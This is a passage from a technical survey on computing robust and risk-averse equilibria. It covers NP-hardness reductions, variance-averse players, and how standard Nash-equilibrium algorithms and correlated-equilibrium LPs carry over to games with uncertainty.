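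When $\rho$ is below $g$, the leader can get a good commitment by playing the best ordinary commitment with probability $1 - \rho/g$ and, with probability $\rho/g$, the strategy that makes the intended reply better than the others by $g$. The intended reply then beats every other by at least $\rho$. If the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most $\rho/g$ compared with the best ordinary commitment. In the example, inspecting with probability 0.6 gets weight 3/4 and certain inspection gets weight 1/4, so the leader inspects with probability 0.7, which happens to be optimal. Hard instances must therefore have a gap $g$ that is small compared with $\rho$.

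### Guessing the near-best set

In ordinary commitment, the leader chooses one of only $n$ follower replies to induce. To guarantee a payoff $v$, a cautious leader must ensure that every follower action either gives the leader at least $v$ or is worse for the follower than some other action by at least $\rho$.

Once we fix which replies are near-best, which of them is best for the follower and which is worst for the leader, all the conditions are linear, and one LP finds the best commitment consistent with those choices. But a follower with $n$ actions has up to $2^n$ sets of near-best replies. The exact algorithm of Gan and colleagues goes through all of them, so its running time is $2^n$ times a polynomial. This is fine for five actions, but with fifty there are about $10^{15}$ sets.

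Using a simpler strategy doesn't solve the problem either. Gan and colleagues construct a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the ordinary best commitment and the security strategy both have guaranteed payoffs at least 1/4 below the optimum.

They prove that it is NP-hard to compute a leader strategy whose guarantee is within $1/(2n)$ of the best possible, where $n$ is the number of follower actions. The reduction is from *exact cover by triples*. Given $3k$ elements and a list of triples of them, the question is whether some $k$ of the triples contain every element exactly once. The leader has one action per triple, and the follower has three kinds of action:

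- A safe action is always the follower's best response and pays the leader $1/k$.
- For each triple there is an action that is near-best only if the leader plays that triple with more than a tiny probability. It pays the leader exactly that probability.
- For each element there is an action that pays the leader nothing. It is near-best unless the triples containing the element have a total probability of about $1/k$ or more.

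To guarantee $1/k$, a leader must cover every element and play each triple either almost never or with probability at least $1/k$. At most $k$ triples can have that much probability, so these triples must form an exact cover.

Suppose there are six elements, so that $k = 2$, and the triples are {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4,6} and {3,5,6}. Any two of them share an element, so there is no exact cover. If the leader plays each triple with probability 1/4, every element has total probability 1/2, but the follower can reply with a triple's action, which gives the leader only 1/4. No strategy does noticeably better. Adding the triple {4,5,6} creates an exact cover, and the leader can then guarantee 1/2 by playing {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} with probability 1/2 each. An algorithm accurate enough to distinguish 1/2 from 1/4, or in general $1/k$ from $1/(2k)$, would solve the covering problem.

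### A quasi-polynomial approximation

For larger errors there is a faster algorithm. For any $\eta > 0$, Gan and colleagues find a commitment within $\eta$ of the best in time

$$O\bigl(m^{\lceil \log(2n)/(2\eta^2) \rceil}\, n \log n\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the number of leader actions. By the sampling argument used for approximate Nash equilibria, every leader strategy $x$ has a simple stand-in $\bar x$ that pays the leader nearly the same against every reply. The algorithm tries every such $\bar x$.

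However, $\bar x$ itself may be a bad commitment, since a small change in the leader's probabilities can bring a harmful reply into the near-best set. The algorithm therefore searches the region around each $\bar x$:

1. Take all the strategies $x$ that pay the leader within $\eta$ of what $\bar x$ pays, against every reply.
2. Choose a target payoff, and list as bad every reply against which $\bar x$ pays the leader less than the target.
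3. For each remaining reply $j$, solve an LP to see whether some $x$ in the region makes $j$ a best response that beats every bad reply by at least $\rho$.
4. Use binary search to find the highest target that succeeds. Only $n$ targets matter, one for each reply.

Within a region, the leader's payoff against each reply is nearly constant, so the target determines which replies are bad. This leaves a choice among $n$ targets instead of $2^n$ sets. Using $\bar x$'s payoffs introduces an error that the proof counts once, but it can enter twice, once for the strategy the algorithm returns and once for the optimum. Achieving an error of $\eta$ therefore requires about four times the stated exponent, and the running time remains quasi-polynomial.

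With 100 actions per player and $\eta = 0.1$, even the stated bound is about $100^{265}$, so this algorithm too is only of theoretical interest. Its existence implies that, for any fixed $\eta$, the problem is not NP-hard unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Gan and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed $\eta$, and the question seems to remain unsettled. The same question for Nash equilibria stayed open for about ten years, until Rubinstein proved a lower bound.

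An optimal commitment can also be hard to compute when the follower plays an exact best response. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) considers a follower who faces random events and evaluates uncertain payoffs by entropic risk, and proves that even an approximately optimal commitment is NP-hard to find. The hardness comes from how the follower's reply varies with the leader's probabilities, which the reduction uses to encode the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

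### Players who dislike variance

Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, study games whose players judge payoffs as investors often judge portfolios, by expected value minus a penalty for variance. Such a player values a random payoff $X$ at $\mathbb E[X] - \kappa \operatorname{Var}(X)$ for some $\kappa > 0$, where the randomness includes the player's own coin tosses.

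Suppose player 1 plays one action with probability $t$ and another with probability $1-t$. Let the two actions have expected payoffs $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and be worth $V_1$ and $V_2$ to this player. The variance of the mixture is the average of the two variances plus $t(1-t)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$, so the mixture is worth

$$t V_1 + (1-t) V_2 - \kappa\, t(1-t)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 .$$

A Nash player values a mixture at the average value of its actions. A variance-averse player values it at less than that average unless the actions have the same mean payoff, so the player's payoff is convex in its own mixture. The worst-case players of the earlier sections have concave payoffs, so they value a mixture at no less than the average.

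An equilibrium must exist if payoffs are concave. If they are convex, one may not exist, because two actions can both be best responses while every mixture of them is worse.

A variant of matching pennies, due to Vincent Crawford, shows the result. Player 2 pays player 1 one unit if both show heads, two units if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. With ordinary players, each shows heads with probability 2/3 in equilibrium. Now let both players be variance-averse with $\kappa = 1$, and suppose player 2 shows heads with probability 0.423. Player 1 then values heads and tails equally, but likes the mixture much less:

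| Player 1's strategy | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.423 | 0.244 | 0.179 |
| Tails | 1.155 | 0.976 | 0.179 |
| Even mix | 0.789 | 0.744 | 0.045 |

When player 2's probability of heads rises past 0.423, player 1 jumps from always tails to always heads.

This game has no equilibrium for any $\kappa > 0$. A player is willing to mix only if both actions have the same mean and the same variance. For player 1, the means are equal only when player 2 shows heads with probability 2/3, and then the variances are 2/9 for heads and 8/9 for tails. The same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed, so neither player ever mixes. In each of the four pure outcomes, one player gains by switching.

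If both matches paid one unit, the means and variances would be equal at an even mix, which would remain an equilibrium. Such cases are exceptional because, if the players mix $k$ and $l$ actions, equal means and variances require $2(k-1) + 2(l-1)$ equations to hold, but the two strategies have only half as many free probabilities. So in almost all games, only pure equilibria are possible. A large random game has a pure equilibrium with probability about $1 - 1/e$, so about 37% of such games have none.

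An equilibrium may not exist even if small regrets are allowed. Fiat and Papadimitriou note that one can easily construct games in which, whatever the players do, somebody could gain about 10% of the total value by switching strategies.

The trouble comes from penalising the player's own randomness. If the penalty covers only the opponent's randomness, as in the model of Mazumdar and colleagues, an equilibrium exists. Let $c_j$ be player 1's expected payoff against column $j$. The variance of the $c_j$ under player 2's probabilities is convex in $x$, so subtracting it leaves a concave payoff. In Crawford's game, the original equilibrium then survives. Player 1 shows heads with probability 2/3 and earns 2/3 on average against either side of player 2's coin, so the penalty is zero.

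Counting the randomness in a player's own mixed strategy causes no difficulty under expected utility, where the player applies a fixed utility function to each payoff and maximises the average. One can replace every payoff in the table with its utility and look for a Nash equilibrium of the new game. An equilibrium also always exists when players like variance, because variance is concave in each player's own probabilities.

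### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

Some games between variance-averse players have an equilibrium and others don't. Fiat and Papadimitriou announced that deciding whether a two-player game of this kind has one is NP-complete. Mavronicolas and Monien (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, report that the proof was flawed, and that Fiat and Papadimitriou acknowledged the gaps but believed them fixable.

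Mavronicolas and Monien prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard for two players who penalise either the variance or the standard deviation, with any positive weight. This means that it stays hard even when all the payoffs are small numbers. They prove the same for games in which many players each choose between two actions.

The two-player reduction starts from a logical formula with $N$ variables. The players have costs, which they want to keep low. Each player can name a *literal* (a variable or its negation), a variable, or a clause of the formula, or choose one of two exit actions.

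- If both name literals, each pays 1, or 2 if the literals contradict each other.
- A player who names a variable pays $N$ if the opponent names one of its two literals, and 0 if the opponent names any other literal.
- A player who names a clause pays $N$ if the opponent names a literal in that clause, and 0 if the opponent names any other literal.
- A player who exits alone pays 1, and the other pays 2.
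- If both exit, they play a version of Crawford's game, with costs between 1 and 1.5.

If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, both players can name one of its $N$ true literals, each with equal probability. Each player's cost is then exactly 1, with no variance. Naming a variable instead has a cost of $N$ with probability $1/N$, for an average of 1. Naming a clause has at least that average cost, because every clause contains a true literal. No other action has an average cost below 1, so this is an equilibrium.

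Conversely, Mavronicolas and Monien show that the players never exit in equilibrium, because Crawford's game has no equilibrium. Exiting against a player who never exits gives a cost of at most 1, so both players must have a cost of exactly 1 with certainty. This is possible only if they name literals that never contradict each other. Each player must also cover every variable, or the opponent could name a missing one and get a cost of 0. Their literals therefore form an assignment. If this assignment made some clause false, a player could name that clause and get a cost of 0. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

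Players who minimise expected cost plus variance are again guaranteed an equilibrium if they can use a mediator, since Mavronicolas and Monien cite a theorem of Brautbar and colleagues that every game between such players has a correlated equilibrium. But Fiat and Papadimitriou observe that Crawford's game has no correlated equilibrium for players with a different attitude to risk, who value a lottery at the average of its best and worst possible payoffs.

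## Which Nash algorithms work for robust equilibria

Crespi and colleagues point out that, once the worst-case payoffs are known, a robust-optimization equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with those payoffs, and they conclude that it is equally hard to compute. The definitions do match, but algorithms for Nash equilibria also rely on payoffs that fit in a table, players who are indifferent between actions, or equations that are linear, and worst-case payoffs can lack all three. If each payoff lies in its own interval, the worst case is again a table and every algorithm works unchanged, but the other cases take more work.

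### Support enumeration

The *support* of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it uses. Support enumeration picks a support for each player, then solves a linear program for probabilities that make each player indifferent among the actions in their own support and leave no other action better. Two players with three actions each have at most 49 pairs of supports to try.

Cautious players need not be indifferent in this sense. In matching pennies, the player who expected heads with probability 0.55, give or take 0.1, mixed evenly, even though heads guaranteed −0.1 and tails −0.3. A weaker property still holds, which is that some opponent strategy in the ambiguity set makes all the supported actions equally good. In this example, that strategy shows heads with probability 0.5.

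Lanzetti and colleagues write that ambiguity sets contain infinitely many behaviours, which effectively rules out enumeration. An algorithm cannot try these behaviours one by one, but it can enumerate the ways the adversary may use its budget. When all actions are at distance 1, the adversary can do one of four things to each of the opponent's columns: add probability, leave it alone, take some of its probability or take all of it. Once the algorithm guesses these choices and the supports, the remaining conditions are linear. With three actions per player, the number of guesses rises from 49 to several hundred thousand.

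A common shortcut also fails for robust equilibria. In an ordinary game without ties, the two players' supports have the same size in every equilibrium, so an algorithm can skip pairs of supports with different sizes. Suppose player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2's coin and 0 otherwise, while player 2 prefers heads. At $\rho = 0.6$, player 1 mixes evenly and player 2 plays only heads, so the supports have different sizes and the shortcut would miss this equilibrium.

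If payoffs are linked across columns, even a correct guess leaves nonlinear equations to solve. In the vendors' game, the correct guess is that both vendors stock both goods and that rain and sun are equally bad for them, which leaves $p^2 - 3p + 1 = 0$.

### Path-following methods

Path-following methods start with an easy game and track an equilibrium as that game gradually turns into the real one. They differ in the game they start from. In John Harsanyi's tracing procedure, which Goldberg and colleagues analyse, each player first responds to a fixed belief about the others' play, and the others' actual play gradually replaces that belief. Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson instead add bonuses to the payoffs for certain actions, large enough to make each player's choice obvious, and then reduce the bonuses to zero.

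Path-following methods need a connected path of equilibria from the start to the end. Browder's fixed-point theorem provides one for continuous functions and extends to best responses that form convex sets, as robust best responses do. The path therefore exists for uncertain opponents, linked payoffs and round uncertainty sets. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest a 1972 method by Curtis Eaves, which cuts the space into small simplices and moves from one to the next. It needs only a subroutine that finds robust best responses by solving an LP or a cone program. Methods that trace smooth curves need more care, because a worst-case payoff has a kink wherever the worst case changes. They can work on the enlarged complementarity problem, which replaces the kinks with either-or conditions.

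One can also follow a path by changing $\rho$. Start with security strategies, which form an equilibrium when $\rho$ is large, then lower $\rho$ to the desired value. In the game of the car and the family, this path leads from "stop and wait" through "decelerate and wait" to the Nash equilibrium "maintain and wait".

The path doesn't reach every equilibrium. In the stag hunt, it starts with both players hunting hare and stays there down to $\rho = 0$. The other two equilibria lie on a separate path. In the mixed equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability $1/8 + \rho$. As $\rho$ rises from 0, this equilibrium moves toward the stag equilibrium and meets it at $\rho = 7/8$, where the path turns back. Neither exists for larger $\rho$.

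Such reversals are a general difficulty. Goldberg and colleagues construct problems whose path changes direction exponentially many times.

### Mixed-integer programming

A complementarity problem becomes a mixed-integer program if each either-or pair gets a yes-or-no variable. For an action with probability $x_i$ and slack $r_i$, in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the constraints are

$$x_i \le b_i,\qquad r_i \le 1 - b_i,\qquad b_i \in \{0, 1\} .$$

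If $b_i = 0$, the player doesn't use the action, and if $b_i = 1$, the action is a best response. A branch-and-bound solver tries values for the $b_i$ and abandons a branch as soon as its LP has no solution. The method only needs everything else to be linear, so it works for uncertain opponents. With 100 actions per player and all distances equal to 1, it needs 802 yes-or-no variables instead of 200. The multipliers need upper bounds too, but in this case the multiplier $\lambda$ never needs to exceed 1, the largest possible difference between two payoffs.

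Unlike a path-following method, the solver can optimise over equilibria. Each player's guarantee is a single variable $u$ in the system, so the solver can find the robust equilibrium with the highest total guarantee, or prove that no equilibrium guarantees player 1 more than a given amount. If payoffs are linked across columns, the products of unknown payoffs and probabilities return, making the program nonlinear as well as mixed-integer and much harder to solve.

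### What solvers guarantee

PATH, the solver that Lanzetti and colleagues used, is a refinement of Newton's method for complementarity problems. At each step it approximates the problem with a linear one, solves that by pivoting, and moves towards the result while tracking a measure of the remaining error. Any solution it reports satisfies the complementarity conditions to within a small tolerance, but it is not guaranteed to find one.

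Loizou's descent methods can also stop far from an equilibrium, because they stop when the gradient, the last step or the last improvement is small enough, and all three can be small there. The penalty itself is the number to check, because it is zero only at an equilibrium.

Gambit, a free software package for finite games, contains enumeration, pivoting, path-following and descent algorithms. For two players, its enumeration program lists a finite set of equilibria from which one can build all the others. This takes exponential time in the worst case. Some of its other programs may return only one equilibrium, or none. The larger obstacle for robust games is that Gambit takes only ordinary games as input. The vendors' game can be written as an ordinary game if nature plays against each vendor, because four players with two options each need a table of only 16 cells. Games with uncertain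 opponents can't be converted directly in this way, because the moves open to the adversary depend on the opponent's strategy.

In two-player games, a missing guarantee for an algorithm matters less because its output can be checked. For any pair of strategies, two linear programs compute the best worst-case payoff each player could have had against the other's strategy. Comparing these with the players' actual worst-case payoffs shows how good the pair is. For round uncertainty sets, the check uses two cone programs instead.

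### Learning dynamics

No-regret learning still leads to coarse correlated equilibria, because it only requires each player's payoff to be concave in that player's own strategy, and worst-case payoffs meet this condition. The average regret over $T$ rounds shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

The same approach can replace the LP for a single robust best response. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) runs a no-regret method against an adversary who answers each decision with an approximately worst-case distribution. The remaining error depends only on the method's regret and the adversary's accuracy. *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) covers games with so many players that only their aggregate behaviour matters, such as games between drivers on a road network. The robust equilibria of these games are the ordinary equilibria of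 a modified game, so standard equilibrium-seeking algorithms find them.

A robust coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over pairs of mixed strategies, and unlike an ordinary one, it can't be summarised as a distribution over the cells of the payoff table. The worst case applies to each round separately, so playing heads in half the rounds and tails in the other half guarantees the matching-pennies player −0.2 on average against the forecast of 0.55, whereas tossing a fair coin in every round guarantees 0.

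Taking the worst case separately in each round can be too pessimistic when payoffs are uncertain. A vendor who faces an umbrella seller and alternates between umbrellas and ice cream has a worst-case payoff of 0 in every round. But if the weather is the same unknown mixture throughout, the vendor's average payoff is at least 1/2.

In zero-sum games, caution about the opponent makes learning better behaved. Ordinary no-regret learners in matching pennies tend to circle around the even mix, and only their average strategies converge. Suppose instead that both players guard against shifts of $\rho$ in total variation, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be their average regrets in guaranteed payoff. A short calculation shows that the sum of their ordinary regrets, averaged over the rounds, is at most

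$$\frac{r_1 + r_2}{\rho} .$$

Each player could always have used a security strategy, so their average guarantees add up to at least $-(r_1+r_2)$. In a round where the ordinary regrets add up to $g$, each adversary can move a share $\rho$ of the probability to the most damaging reply, so the two guarantees add up to at most $-\rho g$. Together, these inequalities imply that the average of $g$ over all rounds is at most $(r_1+r_2)/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and average regrets of 0.001, that is 0.02, so the players' strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds, not just on average.

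General games have no comparable result, even for ordinary players. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, ask whether any rule for adjusting strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Earlier work had found a game in which no rule converges, but that game has payoff ties, and the proof uses a strong definition of convergence. Games without ties have rules that converge, and the simplest moves straight towards a chosen equilibrium.

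Computing the direction of a single step is as hard as finding an equilibrium. That direction defines a line that contains an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues show that one can find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. They conjecture that any convergent rule whose steps take polynomial time would imply P = PPAD, even if it needed exponentially many steps to converge. They also prove that a broad family of standard proof techniques can't establish the conjecture.

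Ordinary games are robust games with $\rho = 0$, so the conjecture would also rule out a fast rule that works for every $\rho$. A simple rule works at the other extreme, because each player can move towards their own security strategy. The conjecture doesn't cover a fixed $\rho$ in between.

### Correlated equilibria

A *correlated equilibrium* asks more than the coarse version, because each player hears the mediator's private recommendation before deciding whether to obey. If $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability of drawing row $i$ and column $j$, player 1 obeys when

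$$\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,(a_{ij} - a_{kj}) \ge 0 \quad\text{for all rows } i, k .$$

These constraints are linear in $\pi$, and *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) states them for any number of players. For two players with 100 actions each, a correlated equilibrium can be found by solving an LP with 10,000 variables and 19,800 such constraints. Some correlated equilibria are also short to write down. By a theorem of Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi, cited in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010), a game with five players and ten actions each has a correlated equilibrium that gives positive probability to at most 451 of the 100,000 action combinations.

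When payoffs are uncertain, one option is to require that following each recommendation is best under every possible payoff table. Duality turns this requirement into a larger LP, which may have no solution. In the vendors' game, ice cream is strictly better if every day is sunny and umbrellas are strictly better if every day is rainy, so whichever product is recommended, a vendor would do better selling the other in some possible season.

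*Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) requires only that each of a mediator's recommendations remain best with a chosen probability. The mediator knows each player's gain from disobeying up to a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a probability of 90%, a recommended action must beat every alternative by at least $1.28\,\sigma$ on average. Multiplying this condition by the probability of the recommendation makes it linear in $\pi$, so the problem is still an LP.

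In the stag hunt, the mediator can recommend that both players hunt stag for $\sigma$ up to about 5.5, but can recommend hare only up to 0.78, because a hunter loses 7 by switching from stag to hare and only 1 by switching from hare to stag. Hunters who fear each other's mistakes tend to favor hare instead. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium for any $\sigma > 0$, because each player is indifferent between heads and tails in its only correlated equilibrium.

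Im and colleagues tested their mediator on three queues of aircraft that share two landing sites. At intermediate confidence levels, total delay was 30 to 35% lower than with a mediator that ignored the errors. Delay rose again at very high confidence levels because fewer recommendations passed the test. *Robust Correlated Equilibrium* (Misra, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a related definition for perturbed costs. It gives a learning algorithm that each player can run separately, and conditions under which an equilibrium exists.

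The LP no longer works when players compare guaranteed payoffs, as in the model of Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas. For example, a vendor told to stock umbrellas is guaranteed only 0 and would rather hedge. The mediator therefore has to recommend mixed strategies, and there are infinitely many of these. Im and colleagues note that robust formulations can become nonconvex.

What remains is a correlated equilibrium of a concave game, and Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, prove that finding one can be PPAD-hard. Their game has two players who each pick a point in a cube. Player 1 wants to be close to player 2's point $y$, and player 2 wants to be close to $f(x)$, where $x$ is player 1's point and $f$ is a function from the cube to itself:

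$$u_1 = -\lVert x - y\rVert^2,\qquad u_2 = -\lVert y - f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

In a Nash equilibrium, $x = y = f(x)$, so $x$ is a fixed point of $f$. In a correlated equilibrium, player 1's best reply to a recommendation is the average of the points player 2 may be playing given that recommendation, and those points are themselves averages of values of $f$. Every recommended $x$ is therefore an average of points $f(x')$, where the $x'$ are also recommended. Anagnostides and colleagues call a set of points with this property a *fixed set*.

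A fixed set need not contain a fixed point. If $f$ rotates a disc by 120 degrees, any equilateral triangle around the centre is a fixed set, but only the centre is a fixed point. The proof slows $f$ down so that each point moves only a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its image. The points of a short cycle are then close together, and their moves are nearly equal. Since the moves add up to zero, each must be nearly zero, and an approximate fixed point is nearby. General fixed sets mix several images, so the proof runs copies of $f$ at several speeds at once and requires the same mixing weights to work for all of them.

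The theorem covers solutions that list polynomially many points, with an error that is small compared with the length of the list. The fixed-set problem is easy if the list can be longer, because applying $f$ about $1/\varepsilon$ times from any starting point gives a sequence whose points form a fixed set up to an error of $\varepsilon$.

Robust games with polyhedral sets have piecewise linear payoffs, whereas this construction uses quadratic payoffs. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove hardness for games with linear payoffs on polytopes and a constant number of players. For polynomially small errors, their result assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI has proved. But the games they construct don't come from robust players, so it seems to be open how hard exact robust correlated equilibria are to compute.

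Some weaker versions are easy to compute. For a fixed error $\varepsilon$, recent algorithms find correlated equilibria of concave games in polynomial time, although the number of rounds grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. Polynomial-time algorithms also exist for concave games if players can deviate only by applying a linear function to the recommended strategy. In ordinary finite games, these linear deviations include every deviation that matters.

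### Sampling small supports

The sampling argument for approximate Nash equilibria only has to rule out gains from switching to a single action. For a robust player, it would have to rule out gains from switching to any of infinitely many mixed strategies.

*Lipschitz Continuity and Approximate Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Spirakis, 2015) extends the sampling argument to players whose payoffs are reduced by a penalty that depends on their own mixed strategy. If the penalty changes by at most $L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$ between strategies $x$ and $x'$, a sample size of order $L^2 \log n/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. This covers payoffs in which each column has an independent round error region of radius $r$, where the penalty is $r\lVert x\rVert$ and $L = r$.

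An algorithm that searches only strategies using few actions can't cover every uncertainty set. Suppose a shipper has 1,000 routes, each of which pays 1 if open and 0 if closed, and up to 100 may be closed. Using all routes equally guarantees an expected payoff of 0.9, but any strategy that uses 100 routes or fewer guarantees only 0, because all of its routes may be closed.

By contrast, small supports are always enough when guarding against the opponent's behaviour. The argument here is a sketch, not a published theorem. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let all actions be at distance 1 from each other. Take a strategically robust equilibrium $(x, y)$ in which player 1's guarantee is $u$, and draw $k$ rows from $x$ and $k$ columns from $y$ to get $\hat x$ and $\hat y$.

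1. The minimax theorem deals with the infinitely many deviations. Player 1's best guarantee against $\hat y$ is $\min_z \max_i (Az)_i$ over the ambiguity set around $\hat y$, so it is enough to find one $z$ there that holds all $n$ rows down. At the equilibrium, some transport plan moves $y$ to a strategy that holds every row to $u$. Apply the same plan to the sampled columns. By Hoeffding's inequality, every row then earns at most $u + \delta$ and the plan costs at most $\rho + \delta$, apart from a small chance of failure. Shrinking the plan to fit the budget raises no row's payoff by more than another $\delta$.
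2. Each column pays $\hat x$ at least what it pays $x$, minus $\delta$. The price $\lambda$ that was best at the equilibrium still gives a valid floor against $\hat y$, and sampling lowers that floor by at most $\delta$. So $\hat x$ guarantees at least $u - 2\delta$.

Player 1 can therefore improve their guarantee by at most $4\delta$. Setting $\delta = \varepsilon/4$ and counting the ways in which either player's sample can fail gives

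$$k > \frac{8\ln(4n+4)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

about four times the bound for Nash equilibria, whatever $\rho$ is. With a million actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 12,162. Unequal distances increase the sample by a factor that depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest.

Trying all pairs of samples and checking each with linear programs takes time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$. An ε-approximate robust equilibrium is also a $(\rho+\varepsilon)$-approximate Nash equilibrium, so when $\rho + \varepsilon$ is a small enough constant, no algorithm is much faster, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD.

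Conversely, an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium leaves each robust player a regret of at most $\varepsilon + \rho$. Li and Li's polynomial-time algorithm guarantees Nash players a regret of at most about 0.30954, so it also finds a robust equilibrium with regret of at most about $0.31 + \rho$.

### Methods and kinds of uncertainty

The table covers two-player games with polyhedral sets. "Fails" means that the method does not work on some games of that kind, and "a larger problem" means one that can be exponentially larger.

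| Method | Payoffs linked only within columns | Payoffs linked across columns | Opponent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support enumeration | Works on a larger problem | Fails | Works on a larger problem |
| Lemke-Howson and Lemke | Works on a larger problem | Fails | Works on a larger problem |
| Path-following | Works on a larger problem | Works on a larger problem | Works on a larger problem |
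| Mixed-integer linear programming | Works on a larger problem | Fails | Works on a larger problem |
| No-regret learning, for coarse correlated equilibria | Works | Works | Works |
| LP for correlated equilibria | Works on a larger problem | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sampling small supports | Fails | Fails | Works |
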